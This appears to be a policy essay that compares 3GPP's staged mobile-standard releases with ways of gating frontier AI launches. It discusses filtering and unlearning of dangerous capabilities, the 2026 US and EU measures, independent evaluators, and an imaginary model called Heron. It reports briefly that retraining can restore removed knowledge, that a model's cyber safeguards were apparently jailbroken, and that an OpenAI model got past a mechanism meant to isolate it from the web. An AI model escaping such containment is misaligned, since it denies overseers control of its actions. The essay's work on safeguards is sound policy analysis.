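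This is the closest AI equivalent to moving one feature to a later 3GPP release. But a phone built without an optional feature can't use it, whereas anyone who stole Fable's weights would get everything Mythos can do.

Developers can also hold back tools. Toh and Jain propose a scale of autonomy from 0, for a system that only responds to prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment. A developer could launch a model near the bottom of the scale and allow more autonomy later. It could enforce this limit in its own app, but customers who use the model through a programming interface can connect tools themselves, as the builders of harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 did.

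### Taking an ability out of the weights

Filters around a model don't help once its developer publishes the weights, because anyone can download the weights and run the model without the filters. The developer would have to remove the dangerous ability from the model itself. Researchers have tried leaving the relevant material out of the training data, removing knowledge of it from a finished model, and confining that knowledge to a part of the model that they can delete.

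#### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. Their software flagged any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist. In the stricter version, they dropped every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training set. In the milder version, they used a small classifier to identify harmless documents among those flagged in the last phase of training, and put these back. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

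The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did as well as before on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to restore that knowledge by training them for 10,000 more steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually failed within several hundred steps. This is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 percent of the models' original training text, so a determined attacker could train them on much more.

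A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or it finds with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this problem by adding another safeguard after training, but none of their defences held when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the information.

Removing whole documents also removes harmless material. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. This reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, with less harm to other abilities. For their largest models, token filtering caused a 7,000-fold slowdown, meaning roughly that an unfiltered model would need only one seven-thousandth of the computation to do equally well on medical text. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging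 for anyone hoping to use the method on the most advanced models.

#### Unlearning and removable parts

A developer that discovers a dangerous ability only after training can use unlearning methods to try to remove it without starting again. These methods often only suppress the ability, and a little further training brings it back. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) proposes a way to make relearning harder. The researchers let a copy of the model relearn some forbidden material and note which of its internal gates open wider. They then push those gates so far shut that small changes to their inputs have almost no effect. Training works by measuring such effects, so an attacker who retrains the model gets little guidance on how to reopen the gates. The researchers leave the other gates alone to protect the model's general usefulness,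 so the method depends on choosing the right ones to shut.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that comes closer to a detachable feature. The developer reserves some of the model's weights for a dangerous subject. Training text on that subject changes only the reserved weights. During training on other text, the software temporarily sets them to zero so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer permanently sets them to zero. In principle, it could keep a complete copy of the model for vetted users and publish the reduced one.

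The separation is harder in an existing model, because its knowledge is spread throughout the weights. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move knowledge of hazardous biology into new "experts", blocks of weights that the model uses only for some inputs. With the earlier masking rule alone, the model still scored 68.4 percent on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology after the researchers deleted the new experts, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Their full method moved more of the knowledge, but deleting the experts still left 30.5 to 36.6 points of it behind, which they removed with a further clean-up step.

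#### Knowledge and skill

All these experiments concern bodies of knowledge, which a developer can try to recognise in the training text. Skills are probably harder to separate. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity to its general ability to understand and modify complex software. If a developer filtered out every text on hacking, the model could still read code closely and notice mistakes, and few programmers would want a model without that ability.

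Even specialised scientific abilities can appear without specialised training. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Such predictions are useful for designing gene therapies, but they could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic had not explicitly trained its models for this task, yet Mythos-class models did better than sophisticated models built for work on proteins.

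So premise 4 holds in its weaker form. A developer that keeps the weights private can release a model while blocking most people from using one of its capabilities, though it will also block some harmless requests. If it publishes the weights, it has to remove the capability. Researchers have made good progress on removing knowledge from fairly small models, but the results don't show that removal would work for a general skill such as finding flaws in software.

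### Whether small steps are safer

OpenAI describes its gradual widening of cyber access as iterative deployment. Supporters argue that a series of modest releases gives society time to adapt and lets real users find faults that tests missed, such as GPT-4o's flattery. If developers kept their models secret for years and then released one, people would have to adapt to a much larger change at once.

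This argument works best if the steps are small. The last doubling of GPT-2's size barely changed how credible readers found its text, but Mozilla's results with Mythos Preview suggest a very large jump from the model Mozilla had used before. The argument also depends on someone using the time between steps well. Glasswing's partners could fix their own code quickly, while the open-source maintainers already had more reports than they could handle.

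Each stage also adds its own risks, and a first stage without incidents may be a poor guide to the next. Vetted defenders have little reason to attack anyone, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of what criminals will do after a public launch. If the last stage is releasing open weights, the developer can't reverse it when something goes wrong. Even a developer that never publishes its weights may only delay open access to similar capabilities for a limited time, since O'Brien and colleagues estimated in 2025 that open-weight models were six to twelve months behind closed ones.

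#### Tiers and tested upgrades

Toh and Jain want regulators or a standards body, rather than developers, to set the conditions of access. They propose three tiers. Small models for learning would be open to everyone, stronger models for research and business would require registration and other checks as their capability rises, and frontier models would go only to vetted organisations, with every use recorded. A model would be assigned a tier on each of four criteria (capability, autonomy, field of use and safety record), and the highest tier would apply. They compare the body that would publish these criteria to the IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards, so their plan is closer to 3GPP than most such plans are.

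Toh and Jain support the plan with argument and other people's results on how easily safeguards can be removed from open-weight models, but they don't test the tiers. The most important boundary, between research models and frontier models, would also depend mainly on tests for dangerous capabilities, and these tests can't reliably show that a model belongs below that boundary.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) does report an experiment, although on simulated robot arms. Each of the robot's skills is a separate module, and a new version has to pass several stages before it replaces the old one. The software checks that the new version fits the rest of the system and obeys its rules, tries it in isolation, and then runs it alongside the old version without letting it control the robot. If the new version causes trouble once in service, the software restores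 the old one.

| After six rounds of upgrades | Immediate replacement | Staged replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations in the final round | 60% | 0% |

Staging lowered performance by about five percentage points and prevented every unsafe activation. The background runs revealed 40 percent of the faults that isolated tests had missed. When a module went wrong after activation, restoring the old version worked in 79.8 percent of cases, but a failure in one case out of five would be alarming for a real robot.

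The experiment demonstrates premise 4 reasonably well for a system made of separate modules. An AI company could copy the background runs by giving a new model real requests and comparing its answers with the old model's before any user sees the new ones. But the company would have to accept or reject the new model as a whole, because a language model's skills aren't in separate modules that the company can replace one at a time.

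#### Use inside the company

Stages that begin with the first outside user omit earlier use by the developer's own staff. In its May report, Anthropic wrote that it had been using Mythos Preview "for the last few months" to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, although its partners had received the model only in early April. The company was looking for flaws so that others could fix them, but it could also use the model for its other work.

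## Who can make developers wait

Premise 5 is that someone can make developers wait. 3GPP itself cannot, because its specifications are voluntary. Phone makers still follow them closely for commercial reasons, most of which don't apply to AI companies.

### Why phone makers go along

A phone that formats its messages differently from the base station can't connect, so hardly anyone would buy it. Operators can also turn away a phone that hasn't passed certification or their own tests. When AT&T closed its 3G network in February 2022, it published a list of phones that would keep working. Some customers whose phones could make calls over 4G still lost service because AT&T hadn't approved those models.

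Patents also give the biggest companies a reason to help write the specifications. If a 3GPP release includes a company's patented invention, every manufacturer that builds the function needs a licence. Members generally promise to license such patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, which limit the price, but the licences can still be lucrative. Qualcomm's published terms for 5G phones set a royalty of at most 3.25 percent of the wholesale price, applied to no more than $400 of that price, so the maximum is $13 a phone. Its licensing business took in about $5.6 billion in the 2024 financial year. Such a company earns more when its rivals follow the specification, so it has little reason to rush out a private version of 5G.

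An AI model works without cooperation from rival developers. Suppose two companies have new models ready in March, but a shared schedule sets the launch for June. If one launches in March anyway, its model works immediately and has no new competitor for three months. A phone maker that did the same with an unfinished 3GPP release would be selling functions that no network supported yet. An AI developer also doesn't collect royalties when a rival adopts its safety tests.

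### Pressure from the market

Agent protocols are the closest thing in AI to the compatibility that the mobile industry depends on. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, and it needs a common way to exchange messages with them. Anthropic published one, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. Its versions are identified by date, and the agent and the tool agree on one when they connect. A developer that ignored the protocol would cut its model off from many tools. But the protocol covers only how a model and a tool communicate, so a model with a dangerous ability to hack into banks' computer systems could still comply with it. Toolmakers could also require a safety certificate, but they would lose customers.

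Insurers might have more reason to care. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) mentions a framework for AI safety audits that the start-up AIUC released in 2025, with advice from several prominent AI companies and more than 250 executives of Fortune 500 companies. AIUC is also in the insurance business, so it can offer cover to companies that pass. But much of the industry has moved away from covering AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. An insurer's interest also stops at the policy limit, since an insurer that pays out at most $50 million loses the same amount in a $50 million accident as in a $50 billion one.

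Cloud companies could refuse to host a model that had failed a test, and most developers would find it hard to serve millions of users without them. However, Google builds frontier models, Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. The biggest cloud companies would often have to refuse their own models or those of a company they partly own.

Large buyers can influence developers, but they don't always want more caution. When Anthropic tried to insist on safeguards for military use of its models, the US government called the company a supply-chain risk, as Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* recounts. Private buyers are more likely to ask for safety evidence, but mostly about dangers to themselves, such as leaked data. A mobile operator suffers if a faulty phone disrupts its network, but a bank that buys a chatbot loses nothing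 if a stranger uses the same model to design a pathogen. Market pressure could probably get developers to put their models through more tests, but it seems too weak to make them hold back a model that customers want.

### What the US government did in 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to leading models from two developers, although Congress had never explicitly authorised it to license AI models. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that set up a system that was supposed to be voluntary.

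Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. A model that was dangerous only in biology would not count. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The public may wait longer. The order expressly rules out using this system to create mandatory licences.

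#### Two models withdrawn

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from supplying Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban applied even inside the United States and covered Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly check every user's nationality.

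The government was worried about a possible jailbreak of Fable's cyber safeguards, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department then relaxed the controls. Customers had both models back on 1 July, nineteen days after losing them.

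#### A launch cut down in advance

As OpenAI prepared to launch GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked it to limit the rollout. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government had to approve each customer and limited the preview to around 20 partners, which was stricter than OpenAI had expected, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected that such an approval process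 keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders, and said it shouldn't become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on or shortly before 8 July, about twelve days after the preview began.

#### Whether this amounts to licensing

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, technology policy specialist Adam Conner argues that the administration now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. He thinks no single step created a licensing system, but the action against Anthropic showed every other developer what might happen if it refused a request. Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to make the power to restrict models temporary, with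 mandatory disclosure and court review.

His think tank is on the left, but Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also called the order an involuntary preapproval system in practice. The legal site Just Security gives some reason to doubt this, arguing that a mandatory permit system would need authority from an existing statute or a new law, and that courts would quickly stop one without either. But export controls are backed by a statute with criminal penalties, and the law firm Spencer Fane thinks those penalties made the voluntary framework coercive.

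"Licensing in practice" seems a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6. OpenAI wanted to launch, the government asked it to wait, and it launched widely once the government approved. But an ordinary licensing system also has published criteria and a way to appeal. According to The Morning Dispatch, the administration finished its framework in August and has shown it only to the participating companies. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that in October outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether companies could also share their models with foreign governments. By contrast, 3GPP publishes its tests but can't make anyone pass them.

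#### The September accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much gentler. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September. They agreed to track their models' abilities in sensitive areas such as biology, block cyberattacks, put a dedicated team in charge of these controls, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the work. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

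The White House first published dates for the accord in December. By 31 December each company has to form its safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

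A company could therefore meet every deadline and launch a new model before its auditor had examined anything. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so an auditor may only be able to confirm that the company follows them. That check would still be useful because, as Deutscher notes, many of the recommended safeguards already exist and sometimes fail. Deutscher cites an OpenAI model that got past a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. An auditor who found such a weakness early could give the company time to fix it.

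### Laws in Europe and the American states

The European Union has a clearer legal power to stop a model. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers to health, safety or society. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable, and to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. In some circumstances, the full report can be up to fifteen working days late. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act still applies to Meta.

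The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the launch, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate a model and require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

European regulators had already delayed chatbots under privacy law. Italy's data protection authority kept ChatGPT out of the country for about four weeks in spring 2023, and Google postponed the European launch of its Bard chatbot that summer after questions from the Irish regulator. Both chatbots remained available elsewhere, so a European gate may delay a model only for Europeans.

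American state laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and regularly summarize for the state any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting incidents. The version the legislature first passed would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban. In 2026, Illinois passed a comparable law, SB 315, that also requires annual independent audits starting in 2028.

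| Measure | Main requirement | Can it stop a launch? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | Not formally |
| US export controls | Permission to supply controlled technology to foreigners | Yes, and it can force a withdrawal |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an auditor and board oversight | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Risk assessment and a report to the AI Office | Yes, but without routine approval beforehand |
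| California SB 53 | Published framework and incident reports | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Published framework and faster incident reports | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure, with annual audits from 2028 | No |

The state laws do give a developer's own promises some legal force. A company breaks California law if it launches without safeguards that its own framework requires for launch. But it can weaken the framework first, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for these companies. California and New York apply their main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the penalty is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

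Premise 5 is therefore true of at least the US government and the European Commission when they choose to act. But neither could recall a Chinese model once its developer had published the weights. Opponents of the June order used a version of this argument. According to Lawfare, their loudest objection to the draft was that it would slow American companies in the race with China.

### Who could write the tests

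If a government makes developers wait for a test, someone has to write the test. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already evaluates frontier models. The June order instead gave the central role to the security agencies and called for NIST to be consulted through the Commerce Department.

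A classified test has one advantage, because a developer can't train its model on questions it has never seen. RAN4 worries about a similar problem, that devices could be tuned to published radio channels. But phone makers can run 3GPP's tests during development and fix what fails, whereas an AI developer facing a secret test has to guess what to fix. Outsiders also can't check whether a secret test is any good. A mixed system might work better, with published methods and practice tasks but secret final questions.

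NIST is also drafting a standard for testing AI, which it hopes to pass on to formal standards bodies. In its comments on the standard's outline, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) compared a general-purpose model with software that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The software takes one kind of image and gives one kind of answer, so its tests are fairly easy to specify. The forum asked for separate guidance on general-purpose models, which are much harder to specify in advance.

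It also asked NIST to distinguish the tests a developer uses while building a system from those that assess whether the finished system conforms to a standard. The mobile industry has made this distinction for years, but AI companies often use the same evaluation for both purposes. It asked, too, for more attention to marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. Measuring this is sensible, but it could make a gate easier to pass over time. If every developer compares its model with rivals already on sale, each small increase in risk could look acceptable as the increases add up.

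The forum wants NIST's draft to go to a joint committee of ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations. National standards bodies vote on that committee, whereas in 3GPP, companies and other member organisations vote. Auditors can already certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, the two organisations' standard for managing AI. A certificate shows that the company has suitable procedures for managing risk, but not that a particular model has passed a test.

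Europe's experience suggests that formal standards could arrive late. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A company that follows these harmonised standards can presume it complies with the matching parts of the AI Act. The organisations missed the original deadline of April 2025, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the legal duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. 3GPP freezes a release without its tests, but European lawmakers decided to wait for the standards. The delay spares companies from guessing what the law requires, but it leaves the public without the protection in the meantime. The Code of Practice avoids some of this problem for general-purpose models because it applies until a harmonised standard exists.

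### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator who sees a model only just before its launch has little time and may not know what the company's staff have already found. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to its employees' and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

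This access covers the period when a company is using a model internally but hasn't launched it, which phone certification has no need to cover. It can also make the company's published claims easier to check. For example, METR could calculate how much AI research at Anthropic had sped up only because it had seen an unredacted report.

Bank examiners, unlike these evaluators, work for regulators who can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. If METR's staff think a model is too dangerous to launch, they can tell Anthropic and publish their reasons, but they can't stop the launch. Both companies also chose their evaluators and agreed the terms with them. METR works at both, so a mistake in its methods could affect the two assessments in the same way. A law could make the arrangement much stronger by giving evaluators a right of access and requiring a regulator to respond to a serious warning.

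### Rivals agreeing on a date

If governments don't set a shared schedule, developers might try to agree on one themselves, but competition law makes this risky. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the four biggest American carmakers of agreeing not to compete on pollution controls and trying to set common dates for installing them. The companies settled and promised not to make such agreements. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit how well their cars cleaned diesel exhaust.

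American courts may not accept the argument AI developers could make, that a release schedule would protect the public whereas the carmakers agreed to do less for it. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court refused to accept the danger of competition itself as a defence.

3GPP has less trouble because its members agree on when to freeze documents, not when to sell products. AI developers could safely copy more of this arrangement if they agreed on tests in an open process and let each company set its own launch dates. But then they would no longer be agreeing to wait together, which was the purpose of the proposal.

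Congress could solve the legal problem by putting a regulator in charge. In 1975 the Supreme Court allowed stock exchanges to fix brokers' commissions because Congress had given the securities regulator the power to supervise those commissions. The AI body that Hassabis suggests, modelled on FINRA, might get similar protection if a law gave a government agency real control over its rules. No such law backs the White House accord. Its signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, but even if the government invited them to those meetings, that wouldn't by itself protect an agreement to delay their launches.

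Legal permission wouldn't stop companies from shaping the rules to suit themselves. A developer with a model nearly ready would want an early date, and one that had just launched would want its rivals to wait. Companies have tried this with standards before. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to join an American fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its code. They won by four votes, and the Supreme Court later held that they could be sued for it. 3GPP's limit on the votes of one corporate group helps prevent such tactics, but it can't remove every suspicion. In 2011 TruePosition, which made technology for locating phones, sued 3GPP, Ericsson, Qualcomm and Alcatel-Lucent, alleging that the companies had used their positions as chairs to keep its method out of Release 9. A court let the case go ahead,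 and the parties eventually settled.

Companies can influence a government's schedule too. A May draft of Trump's executive order would have let the government examine a covered model for up to 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some industry officials pushed for 14 days. Lawfare reports that the White House cancelled the signing ceremony hours before it began, reportedly after calls from its former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. Twelve days later, Trump signed a version that allowed 30 days.

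## An AI release cycle worked through

Several of the mobile industry's rules look useful for AI, although no AI developer could adopt 3GPP's releases as they stand. A developer can state minimum abilities, intended behaviour and dangerous levels of ability before it trains a model, and testers can check one exact version against that statement. If the developer keeps the weights on its own machines, it can give users access gradually and withdraw it later. These parts can be arranged into a cycle of seven steps.

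| Step | Mobile rule it copies | Change it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Declare uses and prohibited levels of ability before training | Members approve a work item description before substantial work begins | The declaration gives minimums and limits, because nobody can list everything the model will do |
| 2. Fix the tests and their version | Each test specification has a version number and belongs to a release | The tests must be ready before the launch |
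| 3. Freeze the model | A frozen release accepts no new functions | The freeze covers weights, instructions, filters and tools, not a text |
| 4. Test that exact version | GCF certifies a particular phone, not a release | Testers also look for abilities that nobody declared |
| 5. Open access in stages | Stages 1, 2 and 3 of a specification freeze one after another | Each stage ends when the model meets a condition |
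| 6. Accept only corrections | After the freeze, 3GPP allows essential corrections | New weights count as a new version, however small the fix |
| 7. Re-test after a change in tools or computation | Members approve matching changes to the tests before publishing a changed core text | A change outside the model can trigger the tests |

The second step reverses 3GPP's order by putting tests before the freeze. 3GPP can let tests follow the freeze because a frozen specification can't disrupt calls by itself, and manufacturers still have to build the phones. A frozen AI model, however, is already a working product that millions of people could be using the same day.

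### An imaginary model called Heron

Heron, its developer and its scores are imaginary. In this illustration, the developer keeps the weights private, and a regulator can hold back the launch.

Before training, the developer declares that Heron is for writing and repairing software. Heron shall solve at least 80 percent of a set of repair tasks, ask before deleting a user's files at least 99 percent of the time, and be at least as honest about its own work as the previous model. The declaration also prohibits two levels of capability: helping a novice with $10,000 and three months make a biological weapon, and breaking into a well-defended company network unaided. The developer can't guarantee that training will leave Heron below these levels, so it also commits to keeping Heron from the general public if testers find it has reached either one.

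An independent group then finalizes Suite 3.0, the set of tests for Heron. It publishes the methods and some practice tasks but keeps the final questions secret. RAN5 can't finish a phone test until someone builds a device with the function, but Heron's testers can try most of Suite 3.0 on the previous model, which takes the same kinds of input. This should expose broken tasks and scoring mistakes. If the old model fails a task completely, a person has to show that the task is possible. People will have to write most of the tests, since METR didn't find model-designed tests useful.

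After training, the developer freezes the weights, the standing instructions, the filters, the tools and the limit on reasoning per answer. It needs to record all these because, as ARC-AGI-3 showed, a different harness can turn a poor score into an excellent one. It also gives the testers a digital fingerprint of the files, so they can check that the version on sale is the one they tested.

Outside testers don't always get that version today. METR (2026) dates its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, 47 days before launch. They were based on a snapshot that a later METR report calls "Model 3 Early". The findings may well hold for the finished model, but outsiders can't tell from an early snapshot alone. Early access is still valuable because it gives testers more time. Heron's testers could start on a snapshot and then repeat the most important tests on the frozen version.

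#### If Heron passes

Heron solves 84 percent of the repair tasks and is slightly more honest than its predecessor. It asks before deleting files in 997 of 1,000 trials, which gives 95 percent confidence that the true rate is above 99 percent. The testers spend 400 hours on the two prohibited levels and fail to get Heron to reach either. They report how long they tried and do not claim to have proved that Heron lacks the ability.

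The developer first opens Heron to 200 vetted software companies. This stage ends after 30,000 sessions without a serious unauthorised action, provided no report of a new danger remains unresolved. The developer counts sessions rather than weeks because four weeks without an incident would mean little if hardly anyone had used the model.

Next, the developer admits 1 percent of the public, who don't behave like vetted companies. If full public use would be a million sessions a day, this group produces 100,000 sessions in ten days. If none of those sessions has a serious failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 0.003 percent, which could still mean 30 serious failures a day after the full launch. The developer therefore still needs to monitor Heron, and be able to withdraw it, after the last stage.

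#### If Heron misses a test

Suppose instead that Heron asks before deleting files in only 960 of the 1,000 trials. Heron's developer could remove the delete command from its own app, but not from tools that customers connect themselves, so a partial launch would have to be limited to the app.

The developer could also retrain Heron, freeze the new version and test it again. The testers would need fresh questions and a limit on the number of attempts. If a model that should fail has a 10 percent chance of passing by luck, five independent attempts give it a 41 percent chance of passing at least once.

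Or the developer could abandon this version, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after confirming that decision. A developer can accept failing a test when its next model is that close. If the next opportunity were 18 months away, it would probably push hard for an exemption.

#### If Heron can do something nobody listed

In another version of the story, Heron passes everything, but in the second week a vetted company notices that Heron can tell who wrote an anonymous post from its writing style, which could expose whistleblowers. The declaration doesn't mention this ability, and Suite 3.0 has no test for it.

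3GPP's freeze doesn't help here because it keeps out new functions, and this function is already in the weights. The developer needs a rule against widening access after a credible report of an undeclared danger, even if the model has met its stated conditions. OpenAI had no such rule when some of its staff felt that the flattering GPT-4o update was slightly off.

While access is paused, the testers measure how well Heron identifies authors. The developer might then block such requests with a filter, restrict Heron to vetted users or withdraw it. The testers add a test for the new ability to Suite 3.1 and run it on older models still on sale, much as 3GPP uses mirror change requests to correct the same error in several releases. The cycle hasn't prevented the surprise, but only 200 companies, rather than the whole public, have had access to the ability.

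#### After the launch

3GPP still repairs old releases. At the June 2026 meeting of its system group, members handled 36 change requests for Release 18 and seven for Release 17, by School of Specs' count. Members also noted that working groups should make such changes carefully because commercial networks already use the frozen releases.

Heron's developer may correct a filter or an instruction after a shorter round of tests, but retraining the weights doesn't count as a correction, because training that fixes one behavior can alter others. 3GPP's criteria for an essential correction also need adjusting. They require a fault to be both frequent and serious, but a rare jailbreak that yields instructions for making a pathogen is worth fixing immediately.

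If the developer raises the limit on reasoning or gives Heron a new tool, the testers repeat the tests for prohibited abilities before users get the change. Outsiders may also build better scaffolds without telling anyone, so the testers could repeat those tests every three months with the best scaffold they can find.

### How much changes in 18 months

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model can complete half the time. On METR's largely software tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours. If the trend holds, the horizon grows over *t* months by a factor of

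2^(t/3.6)

*Rel-20 Planning and Progress in TSG SA* (Jain, 2024) describes the 5G-Advanced part of Release 20 as an 18-month roadmap, a figure that seems to exclude the early work on service requirements. Release 21 takes 24 months from approval of its work package to its final freeze.

| Length of cycle | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75 days | 0.7 | 1.6 times |
| 18 months | 5 | 32 times |
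| 24 months | 6.7 | About 100 times |

Over 18 months, a horizon of 27 hours would grow to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Anyone who fixed the tests at the start of the cycle would be writing them for a very different model from the one released at the end.

The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how human completion times were treated and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. With a 10 percent change in either direction, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 23 to 47 over 18 months. Individual models' horizons are much less certain. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

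Nobody knows whether the trend will last. Cotra estimates slightly under two doublings a year from 2019 through 2025, which would give less than eightfold growth in 18 months. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not appeared by November. Progress could also speed up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

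The extra ability represented by a 32-fold increase in task length also depends on the starting length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate what models do at work. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI had measured on its own research work and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. Real jobs are messier than benchmark tasks, so both sets of measurements can be right. For a release process, METR's tasks may be the better guide to some dangers,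 such as breaking into a network, because the outcome is easy to check.

### How often developers launch models

The developers' own launch dates leave no room for an 18-month cycle.

| Earlier model | Later model | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 2.5 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, restricted, April | Claude Fable 5, 9 June | About 2 months |
| GPT-5.6, limited preview, 26 June | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | 69 days |
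| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | 75 days |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November | 153 days, with Fable 5.1 in between |

*'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) covers OpenAI's September launch, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) covers its November launch. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the date for Fable 5.2. At one model every 75 days, a developer would launch about seven in 18 months. Holding them all back for one numbered release would expose users to the sudden jump that staged release is supposed to avoid.

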